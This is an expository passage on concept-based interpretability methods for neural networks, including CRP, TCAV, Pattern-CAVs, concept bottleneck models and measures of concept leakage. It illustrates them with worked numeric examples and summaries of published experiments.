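CRP restricts this backward pass by setting the relevance of every channel at a chosen layer to zero, except for the selected ones, and then continuing as before. If we select only channel 1 in the example, pixel A receives 4.5 and pixel B receives 1.5, which add up to channel 1's relevance of 6. If we select only channel 2, A receives 1 and B receives 3. The two resulting heatmaps add up to the ordinary one, in which A receives 5.5 and B receives 4.5.

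In a convolutional layer, selecting a channel includes all its spatial positions. Selecting several channels in one layer adds their heatmaps together. Selecting channels in different layers keeps only the relevance that passed through a selected channel in each of those layers. Adding up each channel's relevance within part of the image, such as a bird's head, shows which channels mattered there.

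Separate heatmaps for each channel can correct a false impression given by the combined heatmap. In a dog photograph examined by Achtibat and colleagues, small regions such as the eye dominate the combined heatmap, but the fur channel has a higher total relevance than the eye channel. Fur covers a much larger area, so each of its pixels receives little relevance. For example, a relevance of 4 over 400 pixels is 0.01 per pixel, whereas a relevance of 2 over 20 pixels is 0.1 per pixel.

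CRP can also break a channel down into channels of earlier layers. Achtibat and colleagues do this for channel 102, which they call "animal on branch", in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. For a photograph of a bee-eater, a colourful bird, they traced the channel's relevance back through the two previous convolutional layers. It went to channels they named "wood (horizontal)" and "brown, knobby", which fit the branch, and to "colorful feathers" and "colorful threads", which fit the plumage.

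In this photograph, the channel seems to combine evidence of a branch with evidence of an animal. A furry animal might activate it through different earlier channels. The analysis doesn't show whether the channel needs both kinds of evidence. Testing this would require removing the branch or the bird and measuring the channel's activation again.

Relevance can also separate channels that look alike from their activations alone. In another version of VGG-16, Achtibat and colleagues found four channels that responded to buttons or keys. For a photo of a remote control, the two channels for round buttons had positive relevance, a channel for keyboard layouts had negative relevance, and the fourth was active but had no relevance. For a laptop, the pattern was almost the reverse. All four could reasonably be labeled "buttons", but merging them would hide a distinction the network uses to tell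 the two classes apart.

### Example images chosen by relevance

A heatmap shows where a channel's evidence was, but not what the channel responds to. People usually work that out from the images that activate the channel most. Achtibat and colleagues instead choose the images in which the channel has the highest relevance for a class, a procedure they call relevance maximisation. They then use the channel's heatmap to hide the irrelevant parts of each image.

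For several channels of a VGG-16, the images that activated them most suggested that they respond to white strokes in general. The images in which these channels were most relevant showed that the network mainly used them to detect written characters, including watermarks. One of the channels also helped the network recognise a puma by its whiskers and a spider's web by its threads. Choosing examples separately for each class can therefore reveal several uses of one channel.

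Choosing images by activation and choosing them by relevance sometimes give the same images. Just before a linear last layer, a channel's relevance for a class is its activation times a fixed weight. If the weight is positive, the images with the highest activation also have the highest relevance. The rankings can differ at earlier layers, where the effect of an activation depends on what else is in the image.

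Choosing the images with the highest relevance also shows only those in which a channel supports the class. The keyboard channel counts against "remote control", and to see this one would need the images where its relevance is most negative. Hesse and colleagues found a similar problem with choosing the most activating images.

### Sensitivity along a concept vector

CRP takes the network's channels as they are and asks people to interpret them afterwards. TCAV starts with a concept that a person has chosen. Yeh and colleagues describe the procedure, which has four steps:

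1. Fit a linear classifier to examples with and without the concept, and take its normal (the direction perpendicular to its decision boundary) as the concept vector v.
2. For each photograph of a class, calculate the directional derivative of the class score along v.
3. Count the photographs for which this derivative is positive. Their proportion is the TCAV score.
4. Compare the score with the scores of random concepts, for which random photographs replace the examples of the concept.

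The directional derivative is

S(x) = ∇gₖ(z) · v

where gₖ turns the activations z into the score for class k, and the gradient ∇gₖ(z) lists the score's sensitivity to each activation. If S(x) is 2, moving the activations by a small amount t along v raises the score by about 2t.

The comparison with random concepts is necessary because any vector has a TCAV score, even a meaningless one. In a layer with thousands of neurons, a linear classifier can usually separate two small sets of random photographs. A score of 0.8 for stripes is therefore weak evidence if random vectors often reach 0.8 too.

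TCAV uses only the sign of each derivative, so a class whose score barely responds to stripes can have the same TCAV score as one whose score responds strongly, if both class scores rise in the same proportion of photographs. The TCAV score also describes a whole class, so it doesn't show how much stripes contributed to one prediction or where they were in the photograph.

A user can also take the negative examples from a second concept, such as black hair when studying brown hair. The vector then points from one concept to the other. Yeh and colleagues recommend these relative vectors for deciding which of several concepts matters most, but not for deciding whether any of them matters.

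### The same derivative for every photograph

Just before a linear last layer, the gradient of a class score is the class's weight vector for every photograph, so in the two-channel layer it is always (3, 4). The table compares the relevance of channel 1 with the derivative along that channel's direction, (1, 0).

| Activations | "Vehicle" score | Relevance of channel 1 | Derivative along (1, 0) |
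|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 10 | 6 | 3 |
| (0, 1) | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| (1, 3) | 15 | 3 | 3 |

The derivative is positive for every photograph, so the TCAV score for this direction is 1. Along (1, −1), the derivative is 3 − 4 = −1 for every photograph, so the TCAV score is 0. Every vector, including a random one, has a score of either 0 or 1, so the comparison with random vectors can only show whether the derivative keeps the same sign when we refit the concept vector with different examples.

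The same holds one step earlier if the network only averages each channel over the image before the last layer. It doesn't hold for class probabilities, because their derivatives vary with the photograph and can even change sign when there are three or more classes.

Channel 1 is inactive in the photograph at (0, 1), so it contributes nothing to that score. The derivative is still 3, because the score would rise if the channel became active. Relevance describes what contributed to a prediction, while sensitivity describes how the prediction would respond to a small change. A user who wants to know why the network labelled this photograph a vehicle needs the relevance. Sensitivity is more useful for finding out whether the class depends on a concept missing from the photograph.

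### Reading a concept and adding it

TCAV treats moving along the concept vector as adding more of the concept. But a vector that separates examples well may not point in the direction in which the concept changes the activations.

Suppose wheels add 1 to channel 1 and nothing to channel 2, while a photograph's brightness adds the same amount, d, to both channels. Photographs with wheels are at (1 + d, d), and photographs without wheels are at (d, d). If d varies widely, neither channel alone separates the two groups. Channel 1 minus channel 2 separates them perfectly, because it is 1 with wheels and 0 without, at any brightness. The best classifier therefore has the normal (1, −1).

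Adding wheels to a photograph moves its activations along (1, 0), which raises the "vehicle" score by 3. The derivative along the classifier's normal, (1, −1), is −1, so TCAV with that normal would give a score of 0. This would suggest that wheels lower the "vehicle" score, although adding them raises it for every photograph.

Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, call these two vectors the encoding and decoding directions. The encoding direction, here (1, 0), describes how the activations change when the concept is present. The decoding direction, here (1, −1), contains the weights used to calculate the amount of the concept from the activations. Its negative weight cancels brightness and does not mean that wheels suppress channel 2.

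Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, propose a concept vector that estimates the encoding direction, which they call a Pattern-CAV. A classifier predicts the label t from the activations z. Pahde and colleagues reverse this and predict the activations from the label:

- Classifier: t ≈ v · z + constant
- Pattern-CAV: z ≈ t × v + constant

When there are only two labels, the best v in the second line points from the average activations without the concept to the average with it. In the example, these averages differ by (1, 0) if both sets of photographs are equally bright. Computing this difference is simpler than training a classifier and has no settings to tune.

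A Pattern-CAV can also be wrong, because the averages include anything that tends to accompany the concept. If the photographs with wheels are 0.5 brighter on average, the difference between the averages is (1.5, 0.5). The derivative along that vector is 6.5, more than twice the true effect of 3, while the classifier's normal would still be (1, −1). Roads cause the same problem because they often appear with wheels. Pahde and colleagues leave separating correlated concepts to future research. Pattern-CAVs work best when the examples with and without the concept are otherwise similar.

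### Measured differences between concept vectors

Pahde and colleagues measured how far a concept vector is from the true direction by making pairs of images that differed only in one concept. They added timestamps to photographs of skin lesions, brightened X-rays of children's hands, and changed one body part in computer-generated pictures of birds. They took the difference between the two images' activations as the true direction for each pair.

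Pattern-CAVs were closer to these directions than the classifiers' normals were, at all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG16 and on all three collections. The classifiers were better at separating images with the concept from images without it. Rescaling the activations before training brought the classifiers' normals closer to the true directions, but the Pattern-CAVs were still closer. Some advantage was to be expected, since both a Pattern-CAV and this definition of the true direction are based on differences in activations. However, the change that the concept causes is the appropriate standard for TCAV.

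In the bird pictures, each of ten classes was defined by one part, such as the wings or beak, and the other parts were random, so an accurate network had to use the defining part. Pahde and colleagues measured how far each TCAV score was from 0.5, the score they treat as no sensitivity. In VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, Pattern-CAVs reached the maximum distance of 0.5, but the classifiers' normals did not. In ResNet18, every type of vector reached the maximum distance.

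The measure has two weaknesses. First, a TCAV score of 0 is as far from 0.5 as a score of 1, so a vector that gives the wrong sign throughout also gets a perfect result. Second, the output of the last block of a ResNet18 is averaged and then put through a weighted sum, so any vector measured there would have a TCAV score of 0 or 1, however poor it was. This may explain why all the vectors did equally well in that network, although Pahde and colleagues found that they did not locate the concepts well there.

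The choice of vector also affects attempts to correct a network. Pahde and colleagues trained networks on skin photographs in which some melanomas had timestamps. They trained the networks further with a penalty on the squared derivative along the timestamp's concept vector, to make the output depend less on the timestamp. They ran a second test with real adhesive bandages in the same collection. The table shows the share of LRP relevance that fell on the timestamp or bandage.

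| Network and object | Before correction | Classifiers' normals | Pattern-CAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, timestamp | 62% | 54–60% | 26% |
| VGG16, bandage | 51% | 43–50% | 31% |
| ResNet18, timestamp | 30% | 29% | 28% |
| EfficientNet-B0, timestamp | 55% | 55% | 52% |

The improvement was large only in VGG16. In ResNet18, the relevance hardly changed, but accuracy on images with timestamps rose from 54% to 73% with the Pattern-CAV, compared with at most 60% with a classifier's normal. However, the Pattern-CAV reduced accuracy on images without timestamps from 84% to 76%, while it stayed between 82% and 84% with the classifiers' normals.

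Classifiers remain the better choice for deciding whether a concept is present. Pahde and colleagues give the example of concept bottleneck models built on an existing network, where detecting a concept accurately matters more than knowing how adding it would change the activations.

*Concept Boundary Vectors* (Walker, 2024) builds a vector from the boundary between two concepts instead of their averages. The method pairs activations from opposite sides of the boundary, takes the unit vector from one to the other in each pair, and finds a vector that matches these unit vectors as closely as possible. Walker tested it on a small network that recognises handwritten digits, with each digit as a concept.

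Walker measured the average derivative of the digit scores along each vector. In almost all cases, a boundary vector raised the target digit's score more and lowered the original digit's score more than a classifier's vector did. A longer vector has a larger derivative, so this comparison is fair only between vectors of equal length.

He also tested whether adding the vector from 1 to 2 and the vector from 2 to 3 gives roughly the vector from 1 to 3. Boundary vectors passed this test much more often than classifiers' vectors. But differences between averages pass it exactly, because the average for digit 2 cancels out, so passing is weak evidence that a vector captures what a digit means.

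### Learning both directions together

If the network has separate encoding and decoding directions for a concept, we can calculate the concept's relevance by multiplying two quantities. The encoding direction gives the sensitivity of the score to the concept, and the decoding direction gives the amount of the concept in the photograph.

For the photograph at (2, 1), the decoding direction (1, −1) gives 2 − 1 = 1 unit of wheels. One unit raises the score by 3, so wheels contribute 3. For brightness, the decoding direction (0, 1) gives 1 unit, and the derivative along the encoding direction (1, 1) is 7, so brightness contributes 7. The contributions add up to 10 and match those in the earlier example with the directions (1, 0) and (1, 1). That example gave only the encoding directions because the decoding directions follow from them when the list exactly rebuilds the activations.

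Doumanoglou and colleagues compute this product at every position in an image to make "concept contribution maps" for networks that average each channel before a linear last layer. The maps break down the difference between the image's class score and that of an artificial baseline, where the readings for all concepts are undecided. The full breakdown also includes a correction for imperfect training and an unexplained remainder.

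Their method learns the pairs of directions without labels. It looks for decoding directions that sort the activations at each position into a small number of groups. It then estimates each encoding direction from how the activations vary with the reading, using only positions where the concept seems to be present. Other positions can distort the estimate, because a position that contains one concept, such as a car, often lacks another, such as a tree.

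Training also pushes each decoding direction to be perpendicular to the encoding directions of the other concepts, so that adding a tree doesn't change the reading for cars. To connect the concepts to the network's output, training moves the activations to a point where every concept is undecided and rewards directions for which the network's prediction is also uncertain there. This assumes that ambiguous concepts lead to uncertain predictions, which Doumanoglou and colleagues present as a hypothesis.

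They first tested the method on artificial activations made from three known concepts and two unrelated influences. The learned decoding directions identified all three concepts perfectly, and the encoding directions matched the true ones. Removing the requirement that the directions be perpendicular raised the typical error in the amount of a concept from 0.06 to 0.31. The data fit the method's assumptions, so the result shows that the method can work, but not that real networks meet those assumptions.

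The true directions in real networks are unknown, so Doumanoglou and colleagues altered images to raise the reading along a decoding direction and recorded how the activations moved. For about 90% of the pairs in a ResNet18 and an EfficientNet, this movement had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with the learned encoding direction, which is close agreement in a layer with hundreds of dimensions. This shows that the two directions of a pair belong together, but the pair may not represent a concept that people would recognise.

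Network Dissection provides a comparison with single channels. In the last convolutional layer of a ResNet18 trained on scenes, 414 of the 512 channels matched a label, covering 204 concepts. Slightly fewer of the 512 learned decoding directions matched a label (407), but they covered 269 concepts. On average, the output was slightly less sensitive along the learned encoding directions than along the channels (0.63 compared with 0.69).

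### Relevance for directions

CRP selects channels, but LRP can also assign relevance to directions. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues, 2022) does this by inserting a change of basis into the network. One added step converts the activations into coordinates along new directions, and the next converts them back. This leaves the output unchanged and gives the network a layer in which each neuron stands for one direction.

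The photograph at (2, 1) has coordinates 2 and 1 along the rotated axes v = (0.6, 0.8) and u = (0.8, −0.6). Channel 1's activation of 2 is the sum of 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 from v and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 from u, so its relevance of 6 splits into 3.6 for v and 2.4 for u. Channel 2's activation of 1 is the sum of 1.6 from v and −0.6 from u, so its relevance of 4 splits into 6.4 for v and −2.4 for u. The total relevance is 10 for v and 0 for u.

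LRP can then continue from v or u back to the pixels, which gives a heatmap for each direction. Relevance propagation can therefore handle directions other than single channels, although CRP as Achtibat and colleagues apply it is limited to single channels. But the user has to choose the directions. Chormai and colleagues look for subspaces that carry much of the relevance, which favours directions that matter to the prediction over those along which activations merely vary a lot.

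At the last layer, one can also split the class weights instead of the activations. Yeh and colleagues describe a method that fits concept vectors with classifiers, as TCAV does, and then approximates the weight vector of a class as a sum of a few of them with non-negative coefficients. With the vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1), the closest match to the weights (3, 4) is 3.5 × (1, 1), because an exact match would need a negative coefficient for (1, 0). For the photograph at (2, 1), this approximation gives a score of 10.5 instead of 10, so the leftover part of the weights contributes −0.5.

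Schrouff and colleagues, whom Achtibat and colleagues cite, adapt TCAV to measure contributions. They combine it with integrated gradients, a method that adds up sensitivities along a path from a baseline to the input. This gives a concept's contribution to each individual prediction but, as far as Achtibat and colleagues can tell, no heatmaps that locate the concept.

### From a concept vector back to neurons

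A concept vector is a list of weights on neurons or channels, so the simplest way to link it to particular ones is to look at the largest weights. When Pahde and colleagues did this for the timestamps, the channels with the largest weights in the Pattern-CAV responded to timestamps, while those with the largest weights in the classifier's normal included some that responded to unrelated features. Such channels may help a classifier cancel out an unrelated signal, as channel 2 did with brightness, so a large weight in a classifier's normal doesn't mean that the channel represents the concept.

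In *NEAT*, Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra (2025) trace concept vectors to neurons in GPT-2 large, a 774-million-parameter language model from 2019. For the concept of hate speech, they average the model's last-layer activations over 2,000 hateful comments. They then feed this average into the model as if it were a word and switch off one neuron at a time. The "concept neurons" are those that, when switched off, most change the probabilities of a list of hateful words. Using one average instead of every comment greatly reduces the computation.

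Kavuri and colleagues looked for "male" neurons, which affected masculine words such as "he" and "king" more than feminine ones, and "female" neurons, which did the reverse. They then had the model predict people's gender from short biographies. Switching off one female neuron reduced accuracy for women from 95% to 14%, while accuracy for men stayed at 98%. Switching off 11 male neurons reduced accuracy for men from 98% to 5%.

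These neurons clearly affect gendered words, but they may not represent a broader concept of gender. The researchers selected them for their effect on such words, then measured predictions by summing the probabilities of masculine and feminine words. Neurons that only make "she" more likely than "he" would produce the same result. In a separate test with 561 pairs of sentences, removing 11 neurons reduced the model's preference for the stereotypical sentence from 61% to about 50%, but a model choosing at random would score the same.

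The hate speech result is harder to interpret. After Kavuri and colleagues switched off ten neurons, the average probability of the correct last token in ten hateful sentences was about 0.000005. GPT-2 chooses among roughly 50,000 tokens, so equal probabilities would give each token 0.00002. The altered model did worse than that, which suggests that switching off the neurons damaged its predictions in general. Finding out whether the neurons relate specifically to hate would require repeating the test on harmless sentences.

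### The methods side by side

The table compares the methods by the information they need and the claims they can support. A linear last layer makes the calculations easier to check, but CRP, TCAV and relevance for directions also work at earlier layers.

| Method | What it needs | What it can express | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRP on channels | A backward pass for each selection, and example images for naming the channels | How much a channel contributed to one score, and where in the image | Concepts spread over several channels; the effect of concepts missing from the image |
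| TCAV with a classifier's normal | Examples with and without the concept, and random examples for comparison | Whether a class score tends to rise along the vector | The size and location of the effect; the vector may not point along the concept |
| TCAV with a Pattern-CAV | The same, with examples that differ in little apart from the concept | Whether a class score tends to rise as the concept is added | The size and location of the effect; less suitable for detecting the concept |
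| Encoding and decoding pairs | Many unlabelled images, and labels for naming the concepts | The amount of a concept at each position, and its contribution to the score | Whatever falls into the correction and the unexplained remainder |
| LRP with a change of basis | A set of directions that rebuilds the activations | The relevance of a direction or subspace, with a heatmap | A reason to prefer one complete set of directions over another |

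## Whether a list of named concepts is enough

Relevance and sensitivity measure the effect of each listed concept, but not whether the list covers everything the network used. This matters most when people choose the concepts in advance. There are two main ways to measure what a list leaves out. One is to rebuild the network's weights from the concept vectors and examine the remainder. The other is to build a network that can use only the named concepts and see how much accuracy it loses.

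### Writing a class as a sum of named concepts

The earlier approximation of the class weights (3, 4) used a method that Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation*. They write the weight vector w of a class at a linear last layer as

w = s₁q₁ + s₂q₂ + … + sₙqₙ + r

where each q is the concept vector of a labelled concept, each s is a positive coefficient, and r is the residual, the part of w that the named concepts don't account for. For a photograph with activations z, a concept contributes s × (q · z) to the class score and the residual contributes r · z. With the constant b, these contributions add up to the score exactly.

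Zhou and colleagues obtained the concept vectors by training a linear classifier for each of 660 objects and parts in the Broden collection. For each class, they added concepts one at a time, always choosing the one that shortened r the most while keeping every coefficient positive. They ruled out negative coefficients because people find the negation of a concept harder to understand.

In one photograph that a network labelled "topiary garden", hedges contributed 21% of the score, six other concepts 33%, and the residual 46%. The six included "tail" and "sheep". These may reflect hedges cut into animal shapes, or the procedure may have selected them because Broden had no label that fitted better.

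For a ResNet-50 that classifies scenes, the residual averaged 65.9%. Zhou and colleagues take this to suggest that most of the network's behaviour lies outside the named concepts. That may be right, but the size of a residual is hard to interpret. If 65.9% is the length of r relative to w, then the squared length of r, which the completeness score η uses, is only about 43% of the squared length of w.

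The ban on negative coefficients also makes the residual longer. In the earlier example, the closest positive combination leaves a residual of (−0.5, 0.5), or 14% of the length of w, even though the concept vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1) span the whole plane and η is 1. The exact solution, 4 × (1, 1) − 1 × (1, 0), needs a negative coefficient. A large residual can therefore mean either that the list is missing a concept or that a listed concept counts as evidence against the class.

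Adding directions can shrink the residual even when the concepts are no better. In a layer with 2,048 channels, 660 random directions with coefficients of either sign would leave a residual of about 82% of the length of w, and more random directions would shorten it further. Zhou and colleagues warn that even a very large dictionary of concepts might leave a residual, because the network may use visual features for which people have no concept.

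### Forcing the prediction through the concepts

A concept bottleneck model is a stricter test. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, give one layer of a network exactly one neuron per concept and train each neuron to match people's labels for that concept. The early part of the network, h, turns a photograph into concept scores, and the later part, g, has to predict the class from those scores alone. They compare three ways of training the two parts:

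- Independent: g learns from the true concept labels.
- Sequential: h learns to predict the concepts first, and g then learns from its scores.
- Joint: both parts learn together, with a setting that determines how much the concepts count relative to the final prediction.

The models were tested on knee X-rays and on photographs of 200 bird species. The X-ray task was to grade arthritis from 0 to 3 using ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs. The bird task used 112 concepts, such as wing colour. The standard model was not trained on concepts.

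| Model | X-rays: root mean square error in the grade | Birds: share misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Standard | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The ten clinical concepts were enough to match the standard model on X-rays, but this is a favourable case because radiologists use the same concepts to assign the grade. The bird concepts are also favourable, because Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same labels, by majority vote, so the full list is designed to identify the species. A network could also recognise the species first and then fill in all 112 concepts from it, without using the wings to determine their colour.

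A bottleneck model's accuracy shows whether its concepts are enough for the task, not whether they cover what an existing network uses. Koh and colleagues trained models on images that paired each bird species with its own type of background, then changed the pairings for testing. The standard model misclassified 63% of the birds, and the bottleneck models misclassified 48 to 50%. The standard model evidently relied on the backgrounds, so a list of bird parts would be an incomplete explanation of it, even though those parts were a better basis for classifying the birds.

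### Short lists and residual paths

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) reports results for bird classifiers trained with only 22 of the 112 concepts. An independently trained bottleneck model was 47.6% accurate, compared with 76% for Koh and colleagues' independent model with the full list, although the two experiments may differ in other ways.

One response is to use a hybrid model, which lets some information bypass the bottleneck by giving g extra unlabelled activations along with the named concept scores. When Espinosa Zarlenga added 500 such activations to the 22 concepts, with a training penalty discussed below, accuracy rose by about 26 percentage points to 73.3%. This gain depended on information that the concept scores in the model with only the 22 concepts did not provide.

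Yuksekgonul and colleagues' post-hoc concept bottleneck models apply the same idea to an already trained network. They calculate concept scores by projecting the network's activations onto concept vectors, and one version adds a residual path from the activations to the prediction. Like the residual of Zhou and colleagues, this path keeps the unnamed part separate, so one can measure its contribution.

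But the residual path can also carry information about the named concepts. Koh and colleagues point out that changing the score for "black wings" may then have little effect on the prediction, because the network can still detect black wings through the residual path. The extra accuracy from that path is therefore only a rough measure of what the list lacks.

Concept embedding models pass more information through the bottleneck instead of around it. For each concept, the network produces one vector for "present" and one for "absent", and mixes them according to the concept's score. If the score for wings is 0.8, g receives 0.8 times the first vector plus 0.2 times the second. The network computes both vectors anew for each photograph, so they can also contain information about the beak or the background. As Kůr and colleagues note, such embeddings can retain predictive information that the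 scores do not contain. A user who sees only the score for wings therefore does not see all the information that g receives.

### How a score can reveal more than its concept

Even a single number can carry hidden information. Suppose a model has to distinguish two equally common bird species, and its only concept is "has wings". It gives every photograph of the first species a score of 0.8 and every photograph of the second 0.9. Both species have wings, so both scores are correct if we count anything above 0.5 as "present".

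The concept itself cannot help tell the species apart, but g can classify every photograph correctly by placing a threshold at 0.85. Because of this leakage, the concept scores are enough to recover every prediction, and model completeness is 1 even though the list is useless. If we replace the scores with the true concept labels, the best possible accuracy is 50% and completeness is 0.

If an expert confirms that both birds have wings and corrects both scores to 1, the model assigns every photograph to the second species, and its accuracy drops from 100% to 50%.

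Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, describe how a concept score in a medical model could contain information about something else. Suppose a model recommends cancer treatment using only concepts that doctors can read from a local biopsy, such as how aggressive the tumour looks. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread. If the training data contain signs of spread, the model may encode them in the aggressiveness score. A doctor who corrects that score would then also change the model's hidden estimate of whether the cancer has spread.

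High concept accuracy does not rule out leakage. Parisini and colleagues trained two bottleneck models on computer-generated shapes, and both were 100% accurate on the concepts and the task. When the true concept values replaced the predicted scores, one model did as well as a g trained on the true values, while the other did 67 percentage points worse.

### Measuring leakage

Parisini and colleagues measure leakage with mutual information (how much one quantity reveals about another). Their concepts-task leakage score (CTL) for a concept is

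CTL = max(0, [I(ĉ, y) − I(c, y)] / H(y))

where ĉ is the predicted score, c the true concept label, y the class, I the mutual information and H(y) the initial uncertainty about the class. In the wings example, H(y) is 1 bit. The true label provides 0 bits about the species and the score provides 1 bit, so CTL is 1, its maximum. A second measure, interconcept leakage (ICL), makes the same comparison between pairs of concepts. It is positive if the score for wings reveals more about the score for beaks than the true labels reveal about each other.

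Both measures stayed close to zero, as they should, for models that round their concept scores to 0 or 1, but an older measure, the oracle impurity score, did not. Parisini and colleagues also compared the measures with the accuracy shortfall after correction, the same quantity as the 67 points above. CTL's correlation with this shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 across eight datasets and was 0.72 for the birds.

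This shortfall is an imperfect standard. In the wings example it is zero, because a g trained on the true labels would also reach only 50%. CTL detects the leakage there, but it measures one concept at a time and can miss information spread over several. Suppose the scores for wings and beaks are each 0.8 or 0.9 at random, and the species depends on whether the two scores match. Neither score alone helps predict the species or the other score, so CTL and ICL are both zero, but the two scores together determine the species.

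A model can also have a low leakage score because it doesn't use its concepts to make the prediction. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports leakage scores (CTL) of 0.05 for a standard bottleneck model, 0.10 for a concept embedding model and 0.11 for a related model with probabilistic embeddings. A fourth design, ECBM, scored 0.002 because it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts. Each figure comes from a single training run.

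Mutual information is also hard to estimate for scores with many dimensions. In synthetic experiments, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues found that the stability of their leakage measure depended on the classifier used to estimate it (*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, 2025).

### Removing leakage or making room for it

The simplest remedy is to round each concept score to 0 or 1 before passing it to g, a design that *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) attributes to Havasi and colleagues. In the wings example, 0.8 and 0.9 both become 1, which removes the hidden signal. The model can then no longer tell the species apart, which correctly reflects that the listed concepts don't distinguish them.

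Parisini and colleagues found that giving the concepts more weight in joint training reduces leakage but doesn't eliminate it, and that too much weight can harm the final predictions. They list an incomplete set of concepts among the main causes of leakage, along with concept scores that can hold more information than the labels they represent.

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that eliminating leakage is the wrong goal when the list is incomplete, because an accurate model then needs information that correct concept labels can't provide. He proposes "benign leakage", in which the extra information stays separate from the part that an expert changes when correcting a concept. To encourage this, he adds a training penalty for wrong predictions made when all the concept scores are set to their true values. In the wings example, both scores would be set to 1, so the network would have to store the difference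 between the species elsewhere, such as in the unnamed activations of a hybrid model.

The hybrid model with 73.3% accuracy used this penalty. It predicted the 22 concepts about as well as the independent model did, and correcting its concept predictions improved its species predictions. Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five largest weights for each species in the two models. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, about as many as between two independent models trained from different random starts (4.5). Without the penalty, the average was only 2.0.

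He concludes that common measures give no clear reason to call such a model less interpretable. But the concepts with the largest weights can still contribute only a small part of the score. If five concepts have weights of 2, 500 unnamed activations have weights of 0.1, and all activations are 1, the concepts contribute 10 to the score and the unnamed activations contribute 50. The penalty makes corrections work, but it does not make the 22 concepts a complete explanation. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts this and argues that partial explanations are still useful, since a model without leakage would explain no more and be much less accurate.

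Researchers disagree about which leakage is tolerable. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) accepts controlled leakage about the task when the concepts are insufficient, but says leakage between concepts is always undesirable. Parisini and colleagues, who want to reduce both kinds, note that leakage between concepts may help a model compensate for its errors in predicting them.

### How the labelled images change the explanation

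Even without leakage, the explanation depends on which images people have labelled. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) explained the same scene classifier with two labelled collections, ADE20k and Pascal, both part of Broden. For each collection, they approximated the classifier's predictions by a weighted sum of the labelled concepts. The main concepts for "hockey arena" included grandstand, goal and ice rink with ADE20k, but were plaything and road with Pascal.

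The choice of collection affected other methods too. Of 123 neurons that Ramaswamy and colleagues labelled with Network Dissection, 60 received very different labels from the two collections. One neuron was labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. They also used each collection to train TCAV concept vectors for 32 concepts. The vectors detected their concepts well, but the two vectors for the same concept were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity below 0.1.

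Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect the cause is that Pascal and ADE20k contain different mixes of images. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal images but only 0.5% of ADE20k images. This would fit the earlier finding that a classifier's weights also depend on which unrelated signals it has to cancel. They recommend using labelled images that resemble the network's training data, but admit that few suitable collections exist.

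### Concepts that are harder to detect than the class

Explaining "bathroom" by "bathtub" seems to assume that the network can detect bathtubs at least as easily as bathrooms. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this by training linear classifiers for the concepts on the activations of an ImageNet network. Median normalised average precision, which adjusts for how common each concept or class is, was lower for the concepts than for the classes. It was 7.6% for Broden concepts and 37.5% for scene classes. For birds, it was 2.3% for the concepts and 65.9% for the species.

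They then looked at the five most important concepts that interpretable basis decomposition found for each of ten random scenes. Every scene had at least one concept that was harder to detect than the scene. All five concepts for "bathroom" were harder to detect than the scene, which scored 43.3%. Their scores ranged from 39.9% for "toilet" to 9.6% for "screen door". A vector for "bathtub" that detects bathtubs poorly may partly respond to bathrooms in general, which would make it circular to use "bathtub" to explain a prediction of "bathroom".

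The low percentages partly reflect the measure, which treats every concept as being as rare as one class. Suppose a detector finds 90% of black wings and wrongly detects them in 3% of other photographs. If half the birds have black wings, 97% of its detections are correct, but if only one in 200 does, 13% are. The adjustment applies equally to concepts and classes, so it doesn't explain the gap between them. But a whole network was trained to recognise the classes, while only a linear classifier on fixed activations was trained to recognise the concepts. Koh and colleagues' bottleneck models, trained on the bird concepts directly, got only about 3% of the concept labels wrong.

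### How many concepts people can use

A longer list can cover more of what the network uses, but gives people more to check. Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 people online, most with little knowledge of machine learning. Participants saw explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, marked which concepts were present in each image, and guessed which of four classes the model had predicted. A separate group saw example images for each class instead.

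| Explanation | Concepts recognised, of those present | Median time per image | Correct guesses of the model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example images | – | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

With more concepts, participants took longer and missed more of them, but their guesses hardly changed. The recommended maximum of 32 concepts comes mainly from a separate question about preferences. When participants saw how often explanations of different lengths matched the model, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts and only 6% chose 64. The study therefore doesn't show that explanations stop working beyond 32 concepts. Participants' preference for shorter explanations still conflicts with completeness, since Zhou and colleagues had a large residual even with 660 concepts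 to choose from.

Later label-free methods use large pretrained models to propose or label concepts, which makes long lists easier to produce and reduces the dependence on collections such as Broden. But Espinosa Zarlenga notes that these methods still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks, which suggests that their lists are incomplete too. They also need concepts that can be described in words and a pretrained model that covers the field, which may not exist for specialised tasks. Because of the work on leakage, high accuracy is now weaker evidence that a list is complete.

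### Concepts that experts can contest

The best argument for named concepts is that people who know the subject can check them. A radiologist can look at an X-ray and dispute the claim that it shows a bone spur, but can't dispute the value of an unnamed direction in the same way. In a bottleneck model, the radiologist can also change the concept score and see whether the predicted grade changes.

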